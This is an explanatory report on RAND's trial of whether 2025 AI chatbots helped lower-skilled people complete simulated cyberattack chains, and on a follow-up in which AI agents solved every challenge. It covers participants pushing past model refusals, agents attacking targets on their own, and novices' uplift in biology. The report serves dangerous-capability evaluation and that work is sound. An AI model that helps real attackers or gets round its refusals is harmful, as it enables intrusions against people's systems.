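# The RAND trial of AI assistance for lower-skilled cyberattackers, commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute

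## What the trial asked and how it was run

Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND, a US nonprofit research institute, tested 157 people below expert level to see whether access to AI models helped them carry out simulated cyberattacks. For the most part, participants with AI did not complete whole attacks significantly more often than those without it, and almost nobody in either group completed the harder ones (Aguirre, van Soest et al., *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026).

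The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities, commissioned the study, and RAND published it on 28 May 2026. The results cover only one generation of models and one way of using them. Four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that newer models, running commands on their own, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour.

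### Uplift, and why it takes people to measure it

Uplift is the difference that access to AI makes to what a person achieves. In a human uplift study, researchers measure it by giving similar people the same tasks, letting only some of them use an AI model, and comparing the results.

In the more familiar kind of test, a model attempts the task alone. In December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), UK AISI announced that two OpenAI models had taken over a hardened simulated company network in every run they completed. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards for the test, and it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. That is hard to guess from how well a model performs alone. A person working with a model has to know what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong, carry out the advice and get past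 any refusals. A beginner who cannot follow the instructions may get little use from a model that performs well alone, while a model that cannot finish a task may still get someone past the one step that had stopped them.

Help from a model can even make people perform worse. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as UK AISI was then called, found cases in which language models coached users and fixed their errors in a way that a web search could not, but it also warned that the models were wrong often enough that they might make a novice worse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper that proposes standards for such studies, points out that a treatment effect can be positive, zero or negative, whereas "uplift" implies improvement. RAND estimated a treatment effect in this sense, so its method allowed for a zero or negative result.

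RAND ran the study as a randomised controlled trial (RCT), an experiment that randomly assigns participants to a treatment group, here with AI access, or a control group without it. If participants had chosen for themselves, those who picked AI might have been keener, more experienced or more used to writing prompts, and any of these traits could have raised their scores even if the AI had no effect. Random assignment leaves only chance differences in such traits between the groups, and statistical methods can estimate how large a difference in scores chance alone would produce.

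### The gap that UK AISI wanted to fill

By the time of the trial, security companies had reported that AI models could help with vulnerability analysis, reconnaissance and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), and the first real cases of misuse had become known. Aguirre and colleagues saw a significant gap in knowledge about how the added risk varies with attackers' skill, particularly below the level of expert offensive researchers.

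Beginners matter because they far outnumber experts, and each one who becomes able to finish an attack with AI is a new attacker, whereas speeding up an expert adds none. Security people have long used the dismissive name "script kiddies" for attackers who depend on malicious code prepared by more skilled programmers. Sperisen and colleagues note that without such code, these attackers could not previously exploit even known vulnerabilities. If a model can stand in for the skilled programmer, the number of people able to mount an attack may grow quickly.

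Earlier work had addressed the question without testing people. Before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the institute worked with the security firm Trail of Bits to assess whether language models make cyberattacks easier for novices. It acknowledged that the findings rested on experts' judgement, with no baseline of people working unaided. In 2025, researchers at SaferAI, RAND and other organisations, including Jair Aguirre of the RAND trial, built nine models of cyber risk that estimate uplift from an AI system's benchmark scores. Each risk model breaks an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and the harm they do. These estimates depend on a link between an AI system's score and a person's performance, and checking that link requires a trial with people.

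### Participants, tasks and models

RAND split the 157 participants into a group of 78 with AI access and a control group of 79. It also divided them by skill into novices and more skilled "technical participants", who included people with some cybersecurity background. The study is often wrongly described as a trial of novices alone. RAND wanted to learn about "lower-skilled threat actors", a category that includes anyone short of an expert, and having two tiers let the researchers examine whether AI helps less skilled people more.

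The tasks were capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, security exercises in which participants try to break into a deliberately vulnerable system, find a hidden token called the flag, and submit it as proof. Security students and hobbyists use CTFs for practice and competition. Schachner (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, describes them as a way into offensive security, but a difficult one for novices because the tools are complex and the workflow is hard to see from outside. A newcomer can fail a CTF because they don't know which program to start with.

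Aguirre and colleagues list three skill areas that the challenges covered. In ordinary usage, network operations means working out which machines and services a network contains and how to move among them. Operating system exploitation means gaining rights on a computer that its owner did not grant. Vulnerability discovery and exploitation means finding a flaw in software and using it.

RAND arranged the work in three end-to-end attack chains of differing difficulty. An attack chain is a sequence of linked steps that must all succeed to complete the simulated attack. RAND's summary does not link each chain to one of the three skill areas, and a realistic chain would normally draw on more than one kind of skill. The summary also does not give the chains' lengths, which can vary widely. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two simulated attacks that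 UK AISI built for tests of models alone, one of 32 steps on a corporate network and another of seven steps on an industrial control system.

Completing a whole chain is a severe measure of success because every step must succeed. In a hypothetical chain of five independent steps, a person with an 80 per cent chance at each step finishes about 33 per cent of the time (0.8 to the fifth power). If AI raises the chance at each step to 90 per cent, the person finishes about 59 per cent of the time. With a weaker participant or a harder chain, the chance at each step might be only 30 per cent. That person finishes about once in 400 attempts, and the same gain of ten percentage points per step raises this only to about once in 100. A trial of 157 people could not detect that change in completed chains, even though AI helped just as much at each step. RAND also divided the chains into questions,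 so that it could see where in a chain AI made a difference and did not have to rely on completions alone.

Participants with AI access used leading commercial models of 2025. Aguirre and colleagues name five, in a list that may not be complete because they introduce it with "including": o3 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. Sperisen and colleagues call the models the frontier of August 2025, although Sonnet 3.7 was released that February. The summary does not specify whether participants chose among the models, or whether RAND kept the versions fixed over the months the trial ran. Averaging results over several models can hide a strong one among weaker ones.

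Sperisen and colleagues report that participants used the models as chatbots: the model gave advice, and the participant carried it out on the target system and reported back what happened. An AI agent, by contrast, is a model connected to tools, which runs commands itself, reads the output and continues. The trial therefore measured the combined performance of a model and an inexpert person. Sperisen and colleagues also mention an eight-hour time limit in connection with the harder challenges, but their wording leaves unclear whether participants had eight hours for each chain or for all the work together. This affects how to interpret a failure, because a participant who reached a hard chain with forty minutes left may have failed only for lack of time.

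### Details that RAND's summary omits

According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a finding from a trial like this one should fit into a single sentence that names the population, the task, the kind of AI access, the outcome, the estimated effect with its confidence interval (the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data), what the control group had instead, and the period of the study. RAND's published summary gives the period, the general type of task and the names of models, but it is vague about several of the other details.

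The most important missing detail is whether the control groups could search the web. Aguirre and colleagues write that these groups had no AI access, but the summary does not mention web search. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute defined human uplift evaluations as a comparison with existing tools "such as internet search", which is sensible because any real attacker has a search engine. If RAND's control participants could search, the trial measured what a chatbot adds to the web; otherwise, it measured what a chatbot adds to a person's own memory and whatever was on the machine. The effect ought to be larger without web access, so a small result would be more surprising. Allowing web access also creates a problem, because search engines now place AI-written answers above their results. Control participants who read those answers, or who secretly opened a chatbot, would have received part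 of the treatment, which would shrink the measured difference. The summary does not describe how RAND guarded against this.

The summary does not explain how RAND recruited the 157 participants or where it drew the line between the skill tiers. University students, office workers with an interest in computers and members of a CTF club could all count as lower-skilled, but they would differ in persistence and in how well they already used chatbots. A practical test would also be a better basis for the tiers than self-reported skill. It would also help to know whether RAND randomised separately within each tier, which would have kept the mix of skill equal in the AI and control groups.

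The summary also doesn't give the number of participants per tier and per chain, and the reliability of every comparison depends on those numbers. If the tiers were the same size and everyone attempted every chain, each comparison would be between about 39 people with AI and 39 without, and one extra success would raise a group's completion rate by 2.6 percentage points. If each participant attempted only one chain and RAND spread people evenly, each group would have only about 13 people. One extra success would then raise the rate by nearly 8 points, so the same headline percentages would be much less reliable.

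RAND's summary doesn't say how participants were paid or trained, and both details bear on the explanation of the result. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI helped novices early in a chain partly by motivating them to keep going. A flat fee and a bonus for each completed challenge would motivate the control group to different degrees, which would affect how much motivation AI could add. A novice who has had an hour's introduction to the tools also needs less help from a chatbot than one who has had none. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), an account of a 24-hour CTF in which people worked with an AI assistant, reports a ten-dollar payment for completing the study, a two-minute training video, and a survey beforehand on participants' experience with CTFs and AI tools.

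The summary also doesn't mention preregistration, which means publishing the planned analysis before seeing any data, or identify a primary outcome, the one result by which researchers agree in advance to judge a trial. Aguirre and colleagues report completed chains, progress on individual questions, speed and refusals for two tiers, and they report completion for three separate chains. The more comparisons a trial makes, the more likely it is that some will look interesting by chance. Testing each tier on each chain takes six tests, which give about a one in four chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5 per cent threshold if AI has no effect and the tests are independent. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists a comparable biology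 trial by Hong and colleagues, which was preregistered and studied 153 novices in a laboratory. That trial found no significant uplift on its primary endpoint and a modest benefit at intermediate stages, and readers can tell that it was designed to test the first of these. Readers of RAND's summary can weigh the overall null result against the more suggestive patterns among novices only by the strength of the numbers.

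## Results and what the statistics can support

Access to AI did not reliably increase the number of attacks that participants completed. Aguirre and colleagues describe the uplift in completed chains as "generally statistically insignificant" across the skill tiers. A difference is statistically insignificant, at the usual threshold, if chance alone would produce one at least as large more than 5 per cent of the time. "Generally" allows for exceptions, but the summary doesn't identify any, and Sperisen and colleagues omit the word when they restate the result.

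| Outcome | Novices | Technical participants | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the easiest chain | 18 percentage points higher with AI | 5 percentage points higher with AI | Completion results "generally" insignificant |
| Completing the harder chains | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Too few completions to compare |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster with AI | 1.4 times faster with AI | Insignificant |
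| Uplift by position in the chain | Largest on the first questions | Not in RAND's summary | No figures or test in RAND's summary |

The summary gives differences in completion rates but not the rates themselves. An 18-point gain could mean a rise from 10 to 28 per cent or from 60 to 78 per cent. The summary also gives no confidence intervals or p-values, so readers can only gauge the uncertainty by assuming plausible numbers.

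### How 18 percentage points can be insignificant

Each group's completion rate depends partly on luck. A different 40 novices, or the same 40 on another day, would produce a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how much the difference between two rates typically varies for this reason. For completion rates p₁ with AI and p₀ without it, in groups of n₁ and n₀ people, the standard error is

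√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ )

Going 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed difference gives an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval.

An even split between the tiers would put about 40 novices in each group. If 12 of 40 novices (30 per cent) finished the easiest chain without AI and about 19 of 40 (48 per cent) finished it with AI, the standard error of the difference would be 10.7 percentage points, and its 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −3 to +39 points. Those results would fit a slight hindrance from AI, no effect, or a gain that more than doubled the completion rate.

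On the same assumptions, a trial of that size would reach significance only about two times in five if the real effect were 18 points. To raise that to four in five, a common target, RAND would have needed about 110 novices per group, or 220 in all, which is more people than it recruited across both tiers. Even so, 157 participants is not a small sample for this field. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of such work, and the 16 studies the interviewees discussed had a median of 110 participants.

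Whether a gain is statistically significant also depends on the assumed baseline. If two of 40 novices had finished without AI and nine of 40 with it, the gain would be 17.5 points, which would be just significant under Fisher's exact test, a test suited to small counts. So if RAND's 18-point gain was not significant, either a fair number of novices finished the easiest chain without AI or the groups were smaller than 40.

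### Whether AI helped novices more

Aguirre and colleagues say that the larger estimates for novices "may be indicative" of skill-levelling, in which AI helps weaker performers most and so narrows the gap between them and stronger ones. For completion, the evidence is the 13-point difference between the estimates for novices (18 points) and technical participants (5 points).

That gap is a difference between two differences, so it carries the uncertainty of all four groups. If technical participants, again 40 per group, finished the easiest chain 60 per cent of the time without AI and 65 per cent with it, the interval for the 13-point gap would run from about −17 to +43 points. Even if AI helped both tiers equally, a gap at least this wide would turn up nearly 40 per cent of the time. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a true 13-point gap would require about 430 people in each of the four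 groups, or about 1,700 in total. Only three of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had more than 1,000 participants.

The comparison also depends on whether improvement is measured in percentage points or as a proportional fall in failures. If technical participants had gone from 85 to 90 per cent success, they would have gained only 5 points, but their failures would have fallen by a third, from 15 to 10 per cent. The novices' failures would have fallen by about a quarter, from 70 to 52 per cent, so on that measure AI would have helped the stronger group more. People who already do well on an easy task have little room to gain percentage points, and this alone can look like skill-levelling.

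Competition results seem to support RAND's suggestion. NeuroGrid was a 72-hour contest on the hacking platform Hack The Box, with 120 active teams using AI agents and 958 made up only of humans. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026), the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times the human teams' across all participants, but only 1.69 times among the top 5 per cent. However, teams chose whether to use AI, and the lower-ranked human teams may include many people who signed up casually and tried one challenge, which would inflate the AI advantage at that level. RAND avoided this problem within each tier by randomising, so its estimates of 18 and 5 points are better evidence than the contest's ratios, even though they are very imprecise.

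### The harder chains

RAND's two harder chains have a floor effect, meaning they are so hard that almost everyone fails them. On such tasks, two groups can score about the same whether or not the treatment works, because neither gets far enough to show a difference.

If none of 40 people completes a chain, the true completion rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent, since at that rate a group of 40 would produce no successes one time in 20. If one person succeeds, the upper limit rises to about 11 per cent. If nobody in a control group of 40 succeeded, Fisher's exact test would find a significant difference only if at least six of 40 people with AI did. If AI had raised the true rate from almost nothing to 5 per cent, the trial would most likely have missed it. A 5 per cent rate would mean about 50 successes among 1,000 people attempting a similar attack.

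The biology trial by Hong and colleagues had a similar difficulty. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2 per cent of novices with AI (about four people) completed the full laboratory workflow, compared with 6.6 per cent (about five people) of those with only the internet.

RAND's near-zero scores support the conclusion that people below expert level rarely completed these two chains with 2025 chatbots under the trial's conditions. A true success rate of, say, 30 per cent would be very hard to reconcile with those scores. But the scores can't establish whether AI multiplied a tiny chance of success or left it unchanged.

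### Speed among those who finished

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants did so 1.4 times as fast. Aguirre and colleagues report that neither result was statistically significant, but suggest that the results may point to larger uplift for novices. The novices' more than twofold difference probably fell short of significance because few of them finished or their times varied widely.

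The speed comparison also has a problem that a larger sample would not fix. RAND randomised everyone who entered the trial, but the comparison covers only those who finished, and AI may have changed who finished. Suppose 12 control participants finish in an average of four hours. With AI, 12 equally able people finish in three hours, and seven weaker ones, who would have failed without it, finish in seven. The AI group's average is then about four and a half hours, so AI appears to have slowed people down even though it helped all 19.

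The bias can also run the other way. If a chatbot misleads slower participants until they give up, only the quick ones remain among the finishers, and the AI group looks faster even if AI sped nobody up. More novices finished the easiest chain with AI than without, which makes the first kind of bias more likely there, so the true gain in speed could be larger than 2.2 times. But that assumes the extra finishers were slow, and some may have been quick workers who needed help with a single step.

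NeuroGrid's results were much like the hypothetical example. About 73 per cent of AI teams solved at least one challenge, against 46 per cent of human teams. Among teams that solved something, the AI teams were slightly slower on average, though among the top-ranked teams they were several times faster. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in a later set of Hack The Box benchmarks, teams with AI were faster, but the best human team solved more challenges.

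A fairer way to compare speed is to plot the share of everyone in each group who has finished by the end of each hour, counting people who never finish as still working when time runs out. Random assignment then protects this comparison from selection bias, as it does the comparison of completion rates.

### Onboarding or execution

AI helped novices most on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave participants some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, a boost on every task. If AI mainly gets beginners started, defenders face new attackers who persist for longer, and RAND recommends that companies prepare for increased attacker persistence.

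Help that is equal at every step can also produce this pattern. In the earlier hypothetical chain of five steps, AI added ten percentage points at every step, a pure execution boost. On the hard version, where the chance of success at each step rose from 30 to 40 per cent, the gap between the groups shrinks from 10 points after the first step to less than 1 point after the fifth. On the easy version, the gap grows from 10 points to 26. Uplift that fades along a hard chain is therefore only weak evidence of onboarding, but the same fading along an easy chain would be much stronger evidence. RAND's summary describes the pattern for "the attack chains" together, without separating easy chains from hard ones.

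Scoring each question only among the people who reach it doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 40 of 100 novices pass the first question without AI and 60 of 100 pass with it. The 40 stronger novices in each group have a 50 per cent chance of passing the second question alone and a 60 per cent chance with AI. The 20 who passed the first question only because they had AI are weaker, with a 20 per cent chance alone and 30 per cent with AI. In the control group, 20 of 40 people pass the second question. In the AI group, 24 of the stronger novices and six of the weaker ones pass, or 30 of 60. Both rates are 50 per cent, so AI seems to make no difference on the second question, even though it raised every novice's chance of passing by ten percentage points.

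The early and later questions may also differ. An early question might require only textbook knowledge, such as which program lists the machines on a network, which chatbots are good at supplying. Later steps are more likely to depend on what the participant has already found on the target, which a chatbot can use only if the participant types it in. Participants may also have been tired or short of time by then, or the models may have refused more of their requests. Any of these would make uplift shrink at later steps, even if AI had not taught or encouraged anyone.

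RAND's own account includes motivation, which could work in two ways. A chatbot might keep a discouraged beginner going, or people in the control group might become discouraged because they know that others have AI and they don't. Paskov and colleagues list such expectancy effects, in which participants' beliefs about the treatment change how they behave, among the difficulties that AI makes worse. Any uplift that came from discouragement in the control group would not carry over to real attacks, because attackers outside the trial are not comparing themselves with a group that was given AI.

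Some outside evidence favours the onboarding explanation. Schachner found that AI gave a CTF novice an overview, structure and guidance, and reduced the mental effort of the early stages. But that was a case study, and the AI was an agent framework that could automate and coordinate parts of the work. A trial could test onboarding by giving novices a chatbot for the first question and then taking it away. If they still did better than the control group on later questions, the chatbot would have given them lasting skill or motivation rather than only helping with the first question.

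### "No significant uplift" and "no uplift"

A statistically insignificant result means that the data do not rule out zero uplift. In the assumed example for novices, they don't rule out 30 points either. The observed difference was 18 points, so a true uplift of 36 points would fit the data about as well as a true uplift of zero. The result therefore doesn't show that AI fails to help novices. The best single estimate is an 18-point advantage, but the true figure could be much higher or lower.

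Studies that report "no evidence of uplift" differ greatly in what they could have detected. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a controlled laboratory study by Anthropic that reported this result with eight participants. If such a study put four people in each group and scored them as pass or fail, the difference would be statistically significant only if everyone in one group passed and everyone in the other failed.

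The 5 per cent threshold limits the risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist. That is a sensible priority when deciding whether to approve a drug, but in a test for dangerous capabilities, missing a real effect may be the worse mistake. A safety institute could reasonably act on an uplift estimate that a medical journal would call inconclusive. It would still have to account for the fact that several comparisons were possible, since the most striking of several noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the true effect.

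To show that AI makes no important difference, researchers would need to decide in advance how much uplift is too small to matter, and then find a confidence interval entirely within that margin. If around 30 per cent of each group completed the task, an interval of ten percentage points either side of the estimate would require about 160 people per group. Testing novices on a single chain would therefore take about twice as many participants as RAND had in the whole trial.

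## Guardrails, realism and comparison with other human trials

The RAND trial estimated how much the chatbots of 2025, with their safety restrictions on, helped volunteers who had hours rather than weeks to attack undefended systems. A larger trial would have made this estimate more precise, but criminals work under different conditions, and each difference could make the estimate too high or too low for them.

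### Refusals

Guardrails are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Aguirre and colleagues report that half of the participants with AI access (about 39 people) met refusals, and that 40 per cent of those (about 16 people, or a fifth of the AI group) needed three or more follow-ups. Refusals made participants less efficient, but it is hard to tell how many completed attacks they prevented. Comparing people who met refusals with people who didn't would be misleading, because those who got further into an attack probably asked for more sensitive help.

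The trial therefore measured the models as companies sold them, not everything the models could do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a paper on estimating the risk that remains after a developer adds safeguards, distinguishes three situations: no AI assistant, an assistant without safeguards, and the same assistant with them. RAND compared no assistant with an assistant that had safeguards, which shows how much a product helps attackers while its safeguards are in place. Comparing no assistant with one that lacked safeguards would show how much the model could help if the safeguards failed, or if someone released an equally capable model without them. The difference between the two results would show how much protection the safeguards provide.

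A trial could measure all of this by adding a third group. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a 2024 trial by Anthropic that had three groups and used both an ordinary Claude 3 and a "helpful-only" version, one not trained to refuse. But the trial had only 30 participants, about ten per group if the groups were equal, so it could have detected only a very large difference between the two versions.

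Guardrails also affect some users more than others. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues analysed competitors' chats with an AI assistant during a CTF. People with little or no experience of using AI on security challenges made up just over half of the 41 participants, but their chats contained 91 per cent of the guardrail errors. If RAND's novices also had the least practice with AI, refusals may have reduced their uplift more than the technical participants'.

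Refusals also depend on the subject, so RAND's figures are a poor guide to other fields. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual Use In Silico Biology Tasks*, report that 89.6 per cent of their participants had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards.

### Volunteers, time limits and undefended targets

Some other differences between the trial and real attacks affect every human uplift study. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the RAND-led interview study, rates such problems by how specific they are to language models. Finding suitable participants and building realistic tasks are familiar problems from other fields, and the usual remedies mostly still work. Differences in how well participants use AI also have precedents, but the usual remedies are inadequate.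 The only problem rated as native to language models is that the treatment can change during the trial. The ratings are the researchers' judgement, and the remedies are proposals from the practitioners interviewed, only one of whom worked at an AI company.

Researchers can't recruit practising criminals, so they use volunteers with different motives. A criminal who expects to make money may keep going where a volunteer gives up. On RAND's harder chains, where almost nobody succeeded, more persistent participants might have completed enough attacks to reveal an effect of AI. On the easiest chain, they might have shown a smaller effect, if chatbots helped partly by encouraging beginners to continue. Paying for results would bring volunteers' motives closer to a criminal's, but Paskov and colleagues point out that it would also give the control group a reason to cheat by using AI.

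The eight-hour limit could also have led the trial to understate or overstate uplift. With more time, some participants might have finished a harder chain, and if more of them would have done so with AI than without it, the limit hid uplift. On an easier task, AI may mainly save time, in which case a longer trial would let the control group catch up. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* models the chance of success as a function of the time invested and estimates how long attackers would persist. RAND's completion rates measure success only at eight hours. More time does not guarantee more completions, however. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues gave novices 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, yet few finished the full workflow.

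RAND's targets were passive, with nobody watching for intruders or trying to stop them. The trial's success rates therefore probably overstate what the same people could do against a well-defended network. Sperisen and colleagues add that AI may be helping defenders too, which a test of attackers alone doesn't measure. The effect of active defence on uplift is less certain. A beginner who tries one chatbot suggestion after another may set off alarms, but a chatbot might also help them avoid notice.

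Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, although such tests cost more to build and their results depend on how good the defenders are. The hardened network in UK AISI's December 2026 test had automated protection, but even there, no person or AI system responded to the intrusion, according to Help Net Security.

Real attackers can also choose the method where AI helps them most. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route to an attack does not rule it out on the others. RAND's three skill areas don't include deceiving people, for example, and an attacker who talks an employee into revealing a password may not need to exploit any software. Fixed tasks therefore probably underestimate how much AI can help. Another practitioner, who was working on a cybersecurity study, said the uplift it measured wouldn't matter if its tasks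 weren't realistic.

The practitioners suggest that organisations share the cost of a library of standard tasks, and that researchers ask experts before a trial how well its tasks represent real-world tasks. Aguirre and colleagues also recommend standard benchmarks for uplift in offensive cyber operations.

### Skill with AI and changing models

One practitioner in the interview study expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning about it. RAND's estimate is therefore probably too low for more practised users of the same models. Paskov and colleagues quote a practitioner as saying that studies often confuse how well people can use AI for a task now with how well they could use the same model a few years later, when they have become better at it. RAND's trial measured current ability, although decisions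 about releasing a model often depend on what people could do with it later.

Researchers can measure participants' skill with AI beforehand, balance the groups on that skill, or train everyone. Hong and colleagues gave all participants a four-hour course before assigning them to groups. Even so, people who used the models more heavily were not significantly more successful at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for this analysis. People can use a model heavily without using it well, and four hours may have been too little training.

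A company can also update a chatbot or its filters without telling users. The practitioner with the cybersecurity study had seen the same model start to refuse more requests. RAND's trial ran from September to January, long enough for such changes to matter. Later participants would have received less help than earlier ones if guardrails had tightened, and more if the models had improved. If RAND tested both groups throughout the period, these changes would not bias the comparison between them, but the result would average the effects of several versions of the treatment. Hong and colleagues openly accepted such changes, adding GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through their trial, when the companies released them in August 2025.

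Paskov and colleagues propose that developers guarantee researchers a fixed version of a model for the length of a study. That version may still be out of date by publication, and repeating the trial on a newer one means recruiting new participants. RAND's result is more likely to underestimate than overestimate how much the models of May 2026 could help attackers.

### How other studies compare

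The biology trial by Hong and colleagues was similar in size to RAND's, and both scored people on a long sequence of work. Other studies scored smaller units of work. *Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether code written by AI models helped novices carry out eight attack tasks. Zhang and colleagues scored answers to computer-based biology tasks, and Tang and colleagues followed competitors who all had AI.

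| Study | Participants | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | AI plus internet, or internet only | Completing a laboratory workflow | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without (P = 0.759) |
| Che and colleagues | 38 novices, 101 attempts | AI-written code, or internet only | Steps completed per attempt | 0.88 more steps with code (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71) |
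| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | AI, or internet only | Accuracy on computer-based biology tasks | 4.16 times as accurate with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Tang and colleagues | 41 competitors | More or less experience with AI; no group without AI | Success on tasks taken to the assistant | 62% for the more experienced, 27% for the less experienced |

Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. The actual rates were so low that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. After seeing this, the researchers pooled the results of all five laboratory tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62. RAND's results are similar, with almost no completions of the hardest work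 and positive but uncertain estimates of AI's effect elsewhere.

Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues monitored. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only people who pass one step can pass the next, so an early lead tends to carry over. A further analysis compared how far each participant got and estimated an 81 to 96 per cent probability that AI helped, depending on the task. Because it includes everyone, it avoids the bias of scoring a question only among people who reach it. RAND could analyse its questions in the same way.

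The results of these studies differ partly because a large gain on one step can barely change the number of completed attacks. Suppose an attack has three steps, and a novice's chances of success at them are 20, 50 and 5 per cent. If AI raises only the first chance, to 80 per cent, the completion rate quadruples, but only from 0.5 to 2 per cent. In a group of 78 people, the expected number of completions rises from 0.4 to 1.6, which a trial could not distinguish from luck. If AI instead raised only the third chance, to 50 per cent, the completion rate would rise to 5 per cent. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating measurement on bottlenecks like this third step, where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

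Studies of planning and answering questions can therefore find large uplift where trials of whole projects find little. For example, Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that in UK AISI's own biology research, non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. A person with a good protocol must still carry it out in a laboratory, where most of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial failed.

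The study by Che and colleagues is closest to RAND's because it tested novices on cyberattacks. They chose tasks within a novice's reach, which made a floor effect less likely. The gain was nearly one step per attempt, which does not necessarily mean that more attacks succeeded. This gain was statistically significant, but a second analysis, which combined separate results for the eight tasks, found no significant difference. It estimated a 59 per cent chance that an attempt with AI-written code would get further than one without, with an interval from 46 to 72 per cent, where 50 per cent means no difference.

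These studies disagree about whether AI helps less skilled people most, as RAND's estimates tentatively suggest. Among participants who completed tasks both with and without AI-written code, Che and colleagues found that those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47 per cent of the gap to the top performers. If the ranking used scores without the code, some of this improvement would have happened anyway, because people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in AI's effect by previous biology experience, but nearly all their participants were beginners. Data from a single contest, NeuroGrid, can support opposite conclusions. SecurityBrief US covered it under the headline *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), but the contest's solve rates suggested the reverse.

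In the competition that Tang and colleagues studied, skilled people seemed to get more out of AI. Beginners often gave the assistant too little information and, on hard challenges, kept pursuing a wrong approach, while experts told it what they had noticed and what they suspected. This is weak evidence against skill-levelling, because everyone had AI and the experts might have outperformed the beginners by just as much without it. The researchers also measured experience with AI by asking how many security challenges people had solved with it, which partly reflects skill in security. Of the people who knew little about CTFs but had more experience with AI, 64 per cent reached intermediate or high scores.

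Tang and colleagues also ran the same Claude models as agents, without a person writing the prompts. The best of 12 combinations of model and agent software scored enough points to place second among the human teams, with about four hours of running time in a 24-hour contest. Many competitors were therefore limited mainly by how they used the models, rather than by the models' capabilities.

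## The retest with AI agents and how the result was read

In a follow-up published on 25 June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues at RAND gave the same challenges to AI agents instead of human participants. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and using the models cost less than US$20 for the whole set. The researchers wrote simple prompts that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and they stepped in only when a command stopped responding before it finished.

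| | Trial | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Leading models of 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Who ran the commands | The participant | Claude Code |
| People involved | 157 novices and technical participants | RAND's researchers |
| Group without AI | 79 people | None |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody finished | Agents solved all of them |
| Time | Eight-hour limit | Under an hour per challenge |

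RAND's summary of the retest doesn't include how many attempts the agents needed or whether both models solved every challenge. At these prices, the number of attempts matters less than it would for a person, because an attacker whose agent fails nine times out of ten can run it again.

### A newer model or a different way of using it

Participants in the trial had to pass information between the chatbot and the target themselves, and a beginner could easily leave out the one line of output that mattered. Claude Code avoids that problem because it works on the target directly. It can also make many more attempts. A person who needs two minutes for each exchange with a chatbot can complete 240 in eight hours, whereas an agent that needs ten seconds per command can run 360 in one hour.

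The models had improved too. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete on their own with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Length here means the time a human expert would need. The institute's previous estimate, from November 2025, was a doubling every eight months. These rates imply that the tasks models could complete became roughly two to three times as long between August 2025 and April 2026. Because every step in an attack chain must succeed, an improvement of that size could make rare completions common.

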